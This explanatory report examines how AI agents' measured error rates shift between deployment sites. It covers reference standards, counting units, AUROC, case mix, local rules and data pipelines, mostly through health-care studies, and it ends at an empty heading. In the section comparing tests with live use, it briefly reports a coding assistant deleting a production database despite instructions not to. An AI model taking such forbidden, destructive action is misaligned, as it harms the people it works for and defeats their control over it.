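# Expected Error Rates of AI Agents at New Deployment Sites

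## What counts as an error, a site and an error rate

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and records, with some freedom to choose its next step. Companies use agents to modify code, manage databases and answer customers. Hospitals use related systems to draft clinic notes and summaries. All of these systems make mistakes, and how often they make them can change when the same system moves to another hospital, company or agency, because the cases, local rules, records and tools there differ.

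An organisation about to adopt an AI agent may know that the agent erred in 3% of cases at earlier sites. It still has to decide what error rate to expect at its own site and how closely to monitor the agent's work. The answer is partly statistical, but a surprisingly large part depends on what the 3% was a percentage of and who decided that those cases were wrong. Most of the published measurements come from health care.

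### Agents, sites and reference standards

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only systems that pursue high-level goals through planning, act on their surroundings through tools, and work with some autonomy. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to sign, would probably not qualify, nor would a model that estimates a patient's probability of cancer. But researchers have counted the errors of both in some detail, and counting an agent's errors involves the same difficulties, usually with more steps.

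A site is a place where an agent is deployed, such as a hospital, a company or a state benefits programme, with its own cases, rules, records and tools. Deciding where one site ends and another begins takes some judgement. For example, two clinics that share software but see different patients may be better treated as two sites.

An error rate is the share of cases or actions of a stated kind that the agent got wrong, judged by a stated reference standard. The reference standard is the procedure that settles what the right answer was, such as expert review, a laboratory test or a later outcome. Changing it changes the rate, even if the agent's output stays the same. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) gives an example from dentistry, where software looks for inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. One commercial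 platform found 92.3% of lesions when the standard was human readers' consensus on the same X-ray image, but only 47.9% when the standard was three-dimensional scans that experts read blind. Of the 44 studies the paper examined, 34 had no identifiable reference beyond a human reading of the image the software had processed. Different definitions of sepsis have a similar effect on the measured accuracy of hospital sepsis alarms.

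Sometimes the standard is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated customer-service benchmark. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so an agent could handle one of those tasks correctly and still be marked as failing. Measured accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks.

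### What goes into the count

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with the tool and reviewed 356 of them, each judging notes from their own visits, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18% of the reviewed notes, invented content in 11.5%, and material from the conversation that the tool had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

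The scribe's error rate could also be defined in other ways. The physicians had no concerns about 242 of the notes they reviewed and found at least one problem in the other 32%. They also rated each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 1 to an irrelevant remark about a patient's ability to use a computer, and a 4 to an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never proposed. Only 19 notes, or 5.3%, contained a problem rated 4 or 5. A hospital may well make a different decision about the same tool depending on whether it is told 32% or 5%. Even at the lower rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error, if the notes that nobody reviewed resembled the ones that physicians did.

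The unit matters as much as the severity. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check AI-written notes sentence by sentence, and found invented content in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). The sentences came from 450 notes, so the same count is 0.42 invented sentences per note, and the result looks far better than the 11.5% at Davis only when expressed per sentence. Their omission rate is a share of the sentences in the conversation, of which 3.45% were missing from the notes, or about 3.8 per note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates of invented content, and the low end is the same figure as Asgari's rate per sentence.

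If each step of an agent's task goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, then a task of *n* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. An error rate of 1% per step becomes 18% per task over 20 steps. By the same formula, a patient with ten cases has a 26% chance of at least one error if the error rate is 3% per case. Real agents don't meet either assumption. They catch some of their own mistakes, which lowers the task rate, and their errors tend to cluster, so the same number of errors affects fewer tasks or patients.

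Errors are hard to count even within a single document. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. They had AI models search the notes for errors and a panel of models try to refute each candidate. The panel upheld 618 findings, but many described the same mistake, and grouping them left roughly 265 distinct errors. These errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total, which is the "one in three" of the title.

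Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of 115 notes to see how much the strictness of the review mattered. When they told the panel to reject any finding that it could defensibly reject, 28% of the notes contained an error. When they gave one of the same models the same evidence and asked what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, 97% did. Two clinicians separately reviewed a total of 13 findings that the strict panel had rejected despite rating them important, and judged every one a real error. The strict figure is therefore probably too low, though 13 is a small sample and human reviewers also disagree among themselves. The studies' results are closer when they count errors in the same way. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in the Davis pilot.

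An average error rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time, one on the same tasks in every run and the other on different tasks each time. Staff can learn which tasks to take away from the first agent, but they can't know this in advance for the second. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times to distinguish these cases, and found only modest consistency even in recent models. They also leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because they think averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

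### Why AUROC is not an error rate

Studies of prediction models rarely report an error rate. They usually report the AUROC, which is easy to misread. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows why with the example of ADNEX, a model that estimated the probability of cancer for 894 women with an ovarian tumour. The model classified a woman as high risk if that probability was 10% or more.

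| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flagged, 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of benign tumours that it did not flag, 296 of 460, or 64%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who had cancer, 414 of 578, or 72%. The overall error rate is the share of all classifications that were wrong, 164 false alarms plus 20 missed cancers out of 894, or 21%.

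Adding missed cancers and false alarms together treats them as equally bad, which clinics don't do. The 10% threshold implies that one missed cancer does as much harm as nine unnecessary operations. By that measure, the 20 missed cancers do slightly more harm than all 164 false alarms.

The AUROC (also called the c-statistic) is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of cancer to a randomly chosen woman who has it than to a randomly chosen woman who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX scored 0.91 but misclassified 21% of the women, so an AUROC of 0.91 does not mean a 9% error rate.

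The gap arises because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91. No woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so the model would miss all 434 cancers and the error rate would be 49%. For the same reason, a good AUROC is compatible with a great many false alarms at the threshold a hospital uses, as *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* warns.

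AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. ADNEX underestimated the risk in this group, where there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. At a new site, a model's calibration can worsen while its AUROC stays the same, and its error rate will then change. Estimating an expected error rate from a published AUROC requires at least the threshold, the local frequency of the disease and some evidence on calibration.

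### Four comparisons that look alike

When an organisation compares two error rates, it may be comparing a test set with live use, an old site with a new one, an earlier period with a later one at the same site, or one version of the agent with the next. People often talk about these four comparisons as if they were the same.

Tests can make a system look better or worse than it would be in use. Replit's coding assistant and a New York City chatbot had both looked capable in internal assessments. But in incidents that Rabanser and colleagues collected, the assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and the chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested, by contrast, had no patient record to draw on and filled gaps with invented names, sexes and dates. A scribe with access to the record might have avoided many of these errors, and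 excluding them lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%.

A new adopter needs the comparison between sites. The closest equivalent in the research literature is external validation, which means testing an unchanged model on data from a different place or time than its development data. This definition does not separate the effects of place and time. ADNEX's developers used patients from 1999 to 2012, and the 894 women above came from 2015 to 2019, so the excess of cancers could reflect the passage of time, a different group of patients, or both. Even external validation is rare for AI-written medical summaries. A review cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* found it in only 2 of 30 studies.

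Error rates can also change at a site where nobody has deliberately changed anything. Taylor and colleagues plan long-term monitoring at Davis because the tool's performance and how carefully physicians read its drafts may both drift.

Error counts can change a lot between versions of the same tool. Asgari and colleagues tried a workflow in which the model first broke the conversation into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Over 25 consultations, major inventions rose from 4 with an earlier workflow to 25 with this one, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. The developers could see this effect because they had made the change themselves, but a customer often can't. Fox and colleagues were unable to get a version identifier for any of their three scribes and could only record the dates on which they had produced the notes.

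A launch at a new site tends to change several of these things at once. Suppose one hospital reported an error rate of 3% last spring and another measures 6% this autumn. The second hospital's patients may be harder cases, but the vendor may also have updated the agent over the summer, or the second set of reviewers may be stricter. To isolate the effect of the site, both hospitals would need to run the same version in the same weeks, with the same reviewers counting the same unit.

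### Why an unchecked site can look error-free

Errors are recorded only when someone finds them. Suppose an agent is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a true error rate of 5%. If staff check 100 cases at random and notice 60% of the errors in them, they will record about three. Dividing by the 100 cases checked gives a rate of 3%, while mistakenly dividing by all 1,000 gives 0.3%. If staff check no cases, a dashboard of reported errors will show zero.

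Some errors are also much harder to detect than others. To notice an omission from a note, a reader needs the recording or a good memory of the visit. Missed positives are also hard to detect. Researchers could learn about the 20 cancers that the model had rated low risk in the ADNEX study because the women were due for surgery. A clinic that investigated only the women flagged as high risk would find all 164 false alarms and none of the missed cancers, at least until some of those patients came back ill.

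Organisations sometimes track how much people edit the output because software can log it automatically, but this is a weak substitute for counting errors. At Davis, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and personal habit surely explains much of that spread. Physicians edited 85% of the 960 notes with usable data, although they had no concerns about 68% of the notes they formally reviewed. The samples differ, but many of those edits were presumably matters of taste. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, note that a low edit rate may indicate good drafts, superficial review or automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Self-reporting can also miss errors. In the rollout that *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes, clinicians supplied the safety data by auditing random notes and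 reporting on themselves, so an error that a clinician overlooked while signing could easily escape the audit too.

Wang and Wang recommend that hospitals fix the denominator before launch (for example, all eligible visits or all eligible notes) and log downtime and voluntary non-use separately. They also recommend random audits alongside audits of risky cases. Random audits let a site estimate its overall error rate, because cases staff flag as suspicious will contain more errors than the rest.

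## How different cases and local rules change the error rate

Two hospitals can run the same version of an agent and count its errors the same way, yet measure different error rates. One may send the agent harder cases, or the correct answer to the same case may differ between them. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use.

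### Three kinds of distribution shift

In the usual notation, X is the input, such as a patient's record or a customer's email, and Y is the right answer.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that doesn't change the probability of each answer for a given input. For example, a clinic may have older patients than the last one, but a 70-year-old with the same test results is equally likely to be ill at both. In the notation of *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), where X is the input and Y is the answer, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not.

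Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, P(Y), while the cases with a given answer look the same as before, so P(X | Y) is unchanged. For example, cancer may be rarer at a local hospital than at a specialist centre but look the same on a scan at both.

Concept shift means that the right answer to the same input changes, so P(Y | X) changes. A customer-service agent might be right to approve a $200 refund at one company but wrong to do so at another, where a manager has to approve any refund over $100.

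Real sites seldom differ in only one of these ways. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* that hospitals can differ in their patients' characteristics, baseline risk, how strongly each predictor is related to the outcome, and how often the outcome occurs. The categories also overlap. Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) as well, because when a disease becomes rarer, a patient with given symptoms is less likely to have it. The distinction is still useful because an adopter can often count its own cases and look up its own rules before deploying the agent.

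### The error rate as a weighted sum

Covariate shift can change an error rate even if the agent performs exactly as well as before on every kind of case. If a site's cases fall into kinds 1, 2, 3 and so on, with shares *w* and error rates *e*, the site's overall error rate is

error rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + …

Suppose an agent errs in 2% of routine cases and 12% of complex ones. At a site where 90% of cases are routine, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. At a site where 60% are routine, the same agent's error rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%, twice as high. With these numbers, the error rate rises by one percentage point for every ten percentage points of cases that shift from routine to complex.

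The accuracy of this calculation depends on the categories. "Complex" cases may be harder at a teaching hospital than at a community hospital, and then the 12% won't carry over from one to the other. Good categories have very different error rates, and both sites would sort cases into them in the same way.

### Local rules

For agents, concept shift includes changes in local policies, formularies (the lists of drugs that a hospital or insurer allows or prefers) and escalation rules (when the agent must hand a case to a person). The same recommendation that matched the old hospital's formulary can be an error at the new one.

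The weighted sum gives a rough estimate of how much a missed local rule raises the error rate. Suppose the agent has no information about a rule that changes the right answer in 4% of cases, and it gets all of these wrong. If it also gets 3% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate is 0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 100%, or about 6.9%, more than double what it would be without the rule.

Such errors are at least predictable. The agent will probably make the same mistake whenever the rule applies, so checking a few such cases should reveal it. The site can then add the rule to the agent's instructions. In the notation, the rule becomes part of X, and the right answer to the case and the rule together may be the same everywhere. The agent could still misread the rule or fail to follow it.

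### Why rare problems produce false alarms

Many systems look for something uncommon, such as a disease, a fraudulent claim or a mistake in a document. For these, label shift has a large effect on how far staff can trust an alert. Take a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and give it 1,000 cases at each of two sites:

| | 10% of cases positive | 2% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
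| Positive cases | 100 | 20 |
| Found | 80 | 16 |
| Missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Alerts that are right (positive predictive value) | 64% | 25% |
| Overall error rate | 6.5% | 5.3% |

In general, with prevalence *p* (the share of cases that are positive),

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The overall error rate is *p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity), the same weighted sum as before, with positive and negative cases as the two kinds. In this example, the error rate falls slightly at the site with fewer positives, but the share of alerts that are correct drops from about two thirds to a quarter. A vendor could truthfully report fewer errors at the second site, even though the staff who answer the alerts would find the system much worse there.

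Language models have done well at finding mistakes in radiology reports when researchers planted many of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports, about as many as some of the human readers. Yi and colleagues add that a single pass by such a model produces too many false alarms on real reports, because few of them contain errors.

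The clearest measurements come from Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the text of X-ray reports from three branches of a hospital group in Taiwan, along with the doctors' orders, and asked whether each report contained a laterality error, in which left and right are confused. For the synthetic test set, a radiologist took 889 correct reports and reversed one "left" or "right" in a copy of each, so half of the set was wrong. The other two sets contained real reports, one from the two branches whose reports the team had used to develop its methods and one from the third branch. The last three rows of this table include rates calculated from the published counts.

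| | Synthetic set | Real reports, original branches | Real reports, new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,778 | 7,307 | 1,804 |
| Reports with a laterality error | 50% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Errors caught | 95% | 89% | 89% |
| Correct reports flagged | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Alerts that were right | 98% | 42% | 22% |
| All reports misjudged | 3.4% | 1.8% | 3.3% |

GPT-4o misjudged almost the same share of reports on the synthetic set and at the new branch, but the share of its alerts that were right fell from nearly all to about a fifth. Most of the fall came from errors being rarer in the new branch's reports. If GPT-4o had performed as it did on the synthetic set but only 1% of reports had contained an error, about 32% of its alerts would have been right. The rest of the drop, from 32% to 22%, came mainly from a higher rate of false alarms.

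In the real reports, the overall error rate rose from 1.8% at the original branches to 3.3% at the new branch. The prompt may have suited the original branches better because the team developed it using reports from those branches. Case mix probably contributed too. Reports at the new branch covered an average of 2.5 imaging orders, compared with 2.0 at the original branches, and Weng and colleagues found that false alarms became more likely as the number of orders grew.

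Local conventions also seem to have affected the error rate. Of GPT-4o's 59 mistakes at the new branch, 28 came from treating a legitimate way of writing a report as an error, such as splitting or merging the descriptions of the two sides, even though the prompt explained the institution's abbreviations and conventions. Weng and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for the original branches, so it is unclear how many of the 28 were due to the move.

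A better model would reduce the false alarms, but at 1% prevalence, a checker that catches 90% of errors has to flag fewer than about 0.9% of correct reports for even half of its alerts to be right. Weng and colleagues met this threshold by using GPT-4o to extract the body parts and sides from each report and hand-written rules to compare them. This combination flagged 0.4% of correct reports at the new branch, and 70% of its alerts were right.

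Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a wider range of errors in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*. On 1,000 real reports, only 6.3% of a single-prompt checker's alerts were right. They added one step that removed irrelevant text and another that re-examined each suspected error. This raised the figure to 15.9%, though about five in six alerts were still false. People then had to review 88 reports instead of about 190, and the number of confirmed errors didn't fall.

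Prevalence also depends on what a site counts as an error. Weng and colleagues counted only confusions of left and right, which they found in 1.2% of real reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* gives rates as high as 15% to 20% for errors of all kinds in busy Chinese hospitals. At a prevalence of 15%, 83% of a checker's alerts would be correct if it had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as GPT-4o had at the new branch.

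### Why AUROC falls when patients are more alike

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a change in prevalence alone shouldn't affect it. It does change when cases become more or less varied, because cases with similar risk are harder to rank correctly.

A model can estimate every patient's risk correctly at two clinics and still have a different AUROC at each. For example, half of the patients at the first clinic might have a 5% risk of disease and half a 45% risk, while at the second, half have a 20% risk and half a 30% risk. The disease affects 25% of patients at both clinics, but the AUROC is about 0.77 at the first and 0.57 at the second.

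*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* (Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket, 2017) showed the same effect in simulated populations of 100,000 people with two risk factors. Tripling the spread of one risk factor while keeping its relation to the disease the same raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.80. Changing only the correlation between the two risk factors could raise or lower it. A higher AUROC at a new site is therefore weak evidence that a model suits the site, and a lower one is weak evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

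*Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020) tested six diagnostic models on 4,905 patients with ovarian tumours at 17 centres. The tumours were malignant in 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres and 10% at other centres. At individual centres, the rate ranged from 1% to 44%, and both extremes were in Milan. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

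The models also ranked patients less well when doctors had chosen to monitor the tumour instead of operating. The 2020 study suggests that these tumours were more alike, since most looked clearly benign. Greater similarity among patients also explains about a third of the drop in AUROC when researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new data.

The prevalence calculation above kept sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both are averages over a case mix, like the overall error rate, and can change when the mix does. The ovarian study illustrates this. ADNEX, the tumour model from the earlier example, had a specificity of 64% among women who were all due for surgery. In the 17-centre study, which included women whose tumours doctors were only monitoring, a version of ADNEX had a specificity of 85% at the same 10% threshold. The studies differ in other ways, but adding many plainly benign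 tumours should raise specificity because they are easy to classify correctly.

Developers can build some of the differences between sites into a model. ADNEX takes the type of centre as an input, so the same tumour gets a different estimated risk at an oncology centre than at a local hospital. But this can't capture all the variation between centres. Van Calster and colleagues found that calibration still varied between centres for every model they tested.

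### Splitting a change into its causes

When an agent's error rate rises at a new site, the remedy depends on the cause. Harder cases may call for more staff review, while a change in the correct answers for the same kinds of cases may call for new instructions or new training data. If reviewers have checked enough cases at both sites, the weighted sum gives a simple way to divide the increase between these two causes.

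Suppose the agent from the earlier example moves to the site with a 60/40 mix and errs in 8% of cases there instead of the expected 6%. Reviewers find error rates of 3% on routine cases and 15.5% on complex ones. The change in mix explains 3 points of the rise, from 3% to 6%, and worse performance within each kind of case explains the other 2. In symbols, with primes for the new site,

change = Σ(*w*′ − *w*)*e* + Σ*w*′(*e*′ − *e*).

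The split depends on the order of the calculation. If we change the error rates first and the mix of cases second, worse performance accounts for 1.25 points and the mix for 3.75. Both orders are valid and give the same total of 5 points, so it's best not to give much weight to small differences between the parts.

Real inputs rarely fall into two neat kinds. A patient record may contain hundreds of variables, and some combinations will occur at only one of the sites. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the sites only on cases that could plausibly have come from either. Their method works with any loss, meaning a score for how bad each prediction was. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer 0, the average loss is the error rate. The steps are as follows:

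1. Calculate the average loss on checked cases from the old site and from the new one.
2. Train a separate classifier to guess, from the inputs alone, which site a case came from.
3. Weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it came from the new site, and each new case by the probability that it came from the old one. (This assumes samples of equal size; otherwise the weights need a correction.) Cases typical of only one site then count for little, and both samples come to resemble the same shared population.
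4. Calculate the weighted average loss for each site.
5. Take the differences between the four averages, in order: old site, old site on shared cases, new site on shared cases, new site.

The difference between the first two averages shows how much harder the shared cases are than the old site's usual ones. The difference between the middle two shows how much worse the model does on similar cases at the new site, which is the effect of a changed relation. The difference between the last two comes from cases that are common at the new site and rare or absent at the old one.

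Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. A changed relation between the model's inputs and employment accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the loss, and the other two parts accounted for 0.8 and 1.4, with standard errors of around one point or less. The team had deliberately created this change by leaving people's level of education out of the inputs. Education affects employment, and Marylanders have more of it, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the team added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

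An unrecorded difference in case mix looks the same as a change in the rules. An agent's error rate on "routine" insurance claims might rise because the new insurer's claims are harder in ways nobody recorded, or because the insurer has a different policy on what to pay. Splitting the results by recorded claim type would not distinguish these two causes.

Which cause matters more depends on the application. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examined two models. One predicted hospital readmission and did worse on heart-failure patients than on general patients, mainly because of covariate shift. The other predicted who had health insurance, and its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. In the readmission example, nearly every input variable had shifted significantly,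 but only a few contributed much to the drop in performance. The number of inputs that shift is therefore a poor guide to how much the error rate will change.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024), which extends the WhyShift study of tabular data by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, reports that the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes in tabular data because important variables are missing, while in image recognition, where people label the same picture consistently, most changes are in the inputs. Agents often work with both free text and tables, so it's hard to predict which pattern they will follow.

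Other recent methods look for the causes in more detail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the same two-part split as the formula above and searches for subgroups in which performance has fallen a lot, because a small average change can hide a large one for some people. In lending, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains a credit model's decline, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes whatever is left to the model. That attribution is only as reliable as the earlier tests, since it will include the effect of any difference between borrowers that the lender didn't record.

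Unfamiliar inputs can cause a similar confusion. Some methods look for a changed relation by testing each site's model on the other site's data. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that a model may do badly on this test only because its training data had no inputs of that kind, in which case the method wrongly reports a changed relation.

### When reweighting fails

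All of these methods need checked cases from the new site, which an adopter doesn't have before launch. It can instead reweight, applying the error rate for each kind of case at earlier sites to its own case mix, as in the 90/10 and 60/40 example. Reweighting works if the error rate for each kind of case is the same at the new site as at the earlier ones, and if the earlier sites handled enough cases of each kind. A changed relation violates the first condition, and reweighting can't correct for it.

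The second condition can be partly met. Suppose an earlier site checked 1,000 cases, of which only 10 were complex, and 40% of the new site's cases are complex. The estimate for the new site depends heavily on those 10 cases, and one more error among them would raise it by 4 percentage points. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 61 cases drawn from the new mix, according to a standard formula for effective sample size.

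Reweighting can't correct for kinds of case that the earlier sites never handled, because there is no data on them to reweight. Cai and colleagues showed the difference with two more versions of their employment model. The first was trained on data that included every age but too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting that data and refitting the model raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. The second was trained on data that contained nobody over 25. People unlike those in the training data accounted for 17.2 percentage points of extra loss, almost all of the total, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. If two sites have no cases in common, the split between the effects of different cases and local rules is invalid.

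An adopter can set bounds on how much unfamiliar cases affect the error rate. If 5% of a site's cases are of a kind the agent has never handled, and it errs in 3% of the rest, its overall error rate could be anywhere from about 2.9%, if it gets all the new cases right, to 7.9%, if it gets them all wrong. To narrow that range, the adopter has to either check some of the new cases or rely on assumptions from elsewhere.

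## How different records, data pipelines and tools change the error rate

The same agent could have different error rates at two hospitals that treat identical patients under identical rules, because the hospitals' data pipelines or the tools the agent acts through may differ. The data pipeline records, codes, transfers and formats information about an event to produce the agent's input, and the agent can work only with what reaches it this way. Pipeline differences are harder to spot before launch than differences in cases or rules because the data often look normal.

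### Following one fact to the agent

Whether a patient's record lists a medicine can depend on how thoroughly the clinician asked about it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy varied from roughly 0 to 20%, and about a fifth of the variation in the answers came from systematic differences between clinicians. Those who reported high rates had asked more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Better measurement can even make a model less accurate. If a model was trained on data from clinics that recorded only obvious long-term users, it will give too much weight to a "yes" from a clinic that records every user.

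Next, somebody codes the answer. A medication record usually includes a route, such as by mouth or as eye drops. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which hospital alerts fired wrongly or failed to fire because of how the software handled routes. One common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body. Units can cause similar trouble, since a dose stored as "0.5" might be in grams at one hospital and milligrams at another.

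*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that new entries at the University of Michigan's hospital typically took between a day and a week to reach its research database. An agent that relied on that database could miss a drug a patient started yesterday.

The agent then has to retrieve the record. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists renamed columns, revoked credentials and fields whose meaning has changed among the common causes of pipeline failure. Missing permissions can be especially misleading. If the agent's account can't open psychiatric prescriptions, a search for them may return an empty list, just as it would for a patient who has none.

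Software usually formats the result with a template before the agent reads it. The template might cut off a long medication list or print a missing value as zero. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an example from outside health care, a system that combined several detectors to identify AI-generated images. It gave unreadable images a score of 0.0, which also meant "confidently real", so each one counted as a confident vote for "real". The same code had produced the training data, which therefore had the same fault.

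Finally, the agent has to interpret the text. In an American hospital, "ASA" can mean aspirin or a score for a patient's fitness for anaesthesia. The staff know which meaning a given form uses, but a newly deployed agent may have to guess.

### How much the pipeline costs by itself

Researchers can rarely separate the effect of the pipeline from that of a new place or a later year. Ötles and colleagues did so for a model that predicted which hospital patients would become infected with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The model scored 26,864 hospital stays from a live feed between July 2020 and June 2021 in silent running, meaning that nobody acted on its outputs. The team later extracted the data for the same stays from the research database and ran the model again.

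The AUROC was 0.783 on the database and 0.767 on the live feed, so the change of pipeline lowered it by 0.016. The passage of a year did not lower it, since the AUROC on the previous year's database records was 0.778. None of these differences was statistically significant. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two pipelines at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Most of the discrepancies had little effect on the predictions, but those in medication histories had the largest effect. When the team substituted the database's medication histories in the first half-year of live data, the AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

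A small change in AUROC can accompany a larger change in how many false alarms staff see for each correct alert. At a fixed threshold, 3.6% of the model's alerts were correct on the earlier year's database records and 2.6% were correct in live use, so false alarms per correct alert rose from about 27 to about 37. The live data also came from a later year, so the change in pipeline may account for only part of the rise.

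Average performance also hides a few severe failures. Only 46 stays had risk scores that differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of them, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days.

Models that use more fields may be more exposed to gaps in live data. *Development of a machine learning model* compares two models for predicting demand for intensive-care beds at a British hospital trust. The model with more inputs lost more performance in live use, partly because some fields from patients' assessments before surgery were less complete then than in the historical data. Staff had apparently filled in the historical fields later.

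Filling gaps in records is normally an improvement, but it can remove a cue that a model depends on. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its most useful input was whether the reason for the appointment was "None Given". As records became more complete, the share of such appointments fell from 13–15% in 2015–2019 to 5–6% some years later. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a silent test on 5,882 appointments, though the mix of appointments had also changed.

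Pipeline changes don't always cause a visible drop in performance. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) moved a model at Stanford from historical to live data. Some inputs didn't map cleanly, and an update to the record system changed the names of medicines during the study. The AUROC was 0.77 on live data and 0.76 on historical data. But the confidence interval for the live estimate was 0.66 to 0.87, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

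### Failures that raise no alarm

Conventional software often stops when it receives something it can't process, but a language model will usually write something anyway. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs and more than 4,000 automated tests. In one case, a logging bug saved a web error page where the agent expected news. All the tests passed, but the language model turned the page into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis", a fictitious emergency at a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent the report to the user as a routine digest.

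People reading the output caught about 70% of the failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu studied a single system and included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, so the share of all agent failures that are silent could be much lower. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents. That sample is also selective, since it leaves out failures that nobody noticed or reported.

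Redundancy can also hide a fault. In the image-detection system, a numerical error once disabled three of the five detectors, but the software still reported the other two's verdict as a consensus of all five. The same document received a 100% probability of being AI-generated on one run and 2% on another.

### The same diagnosis code with different evidence behind it

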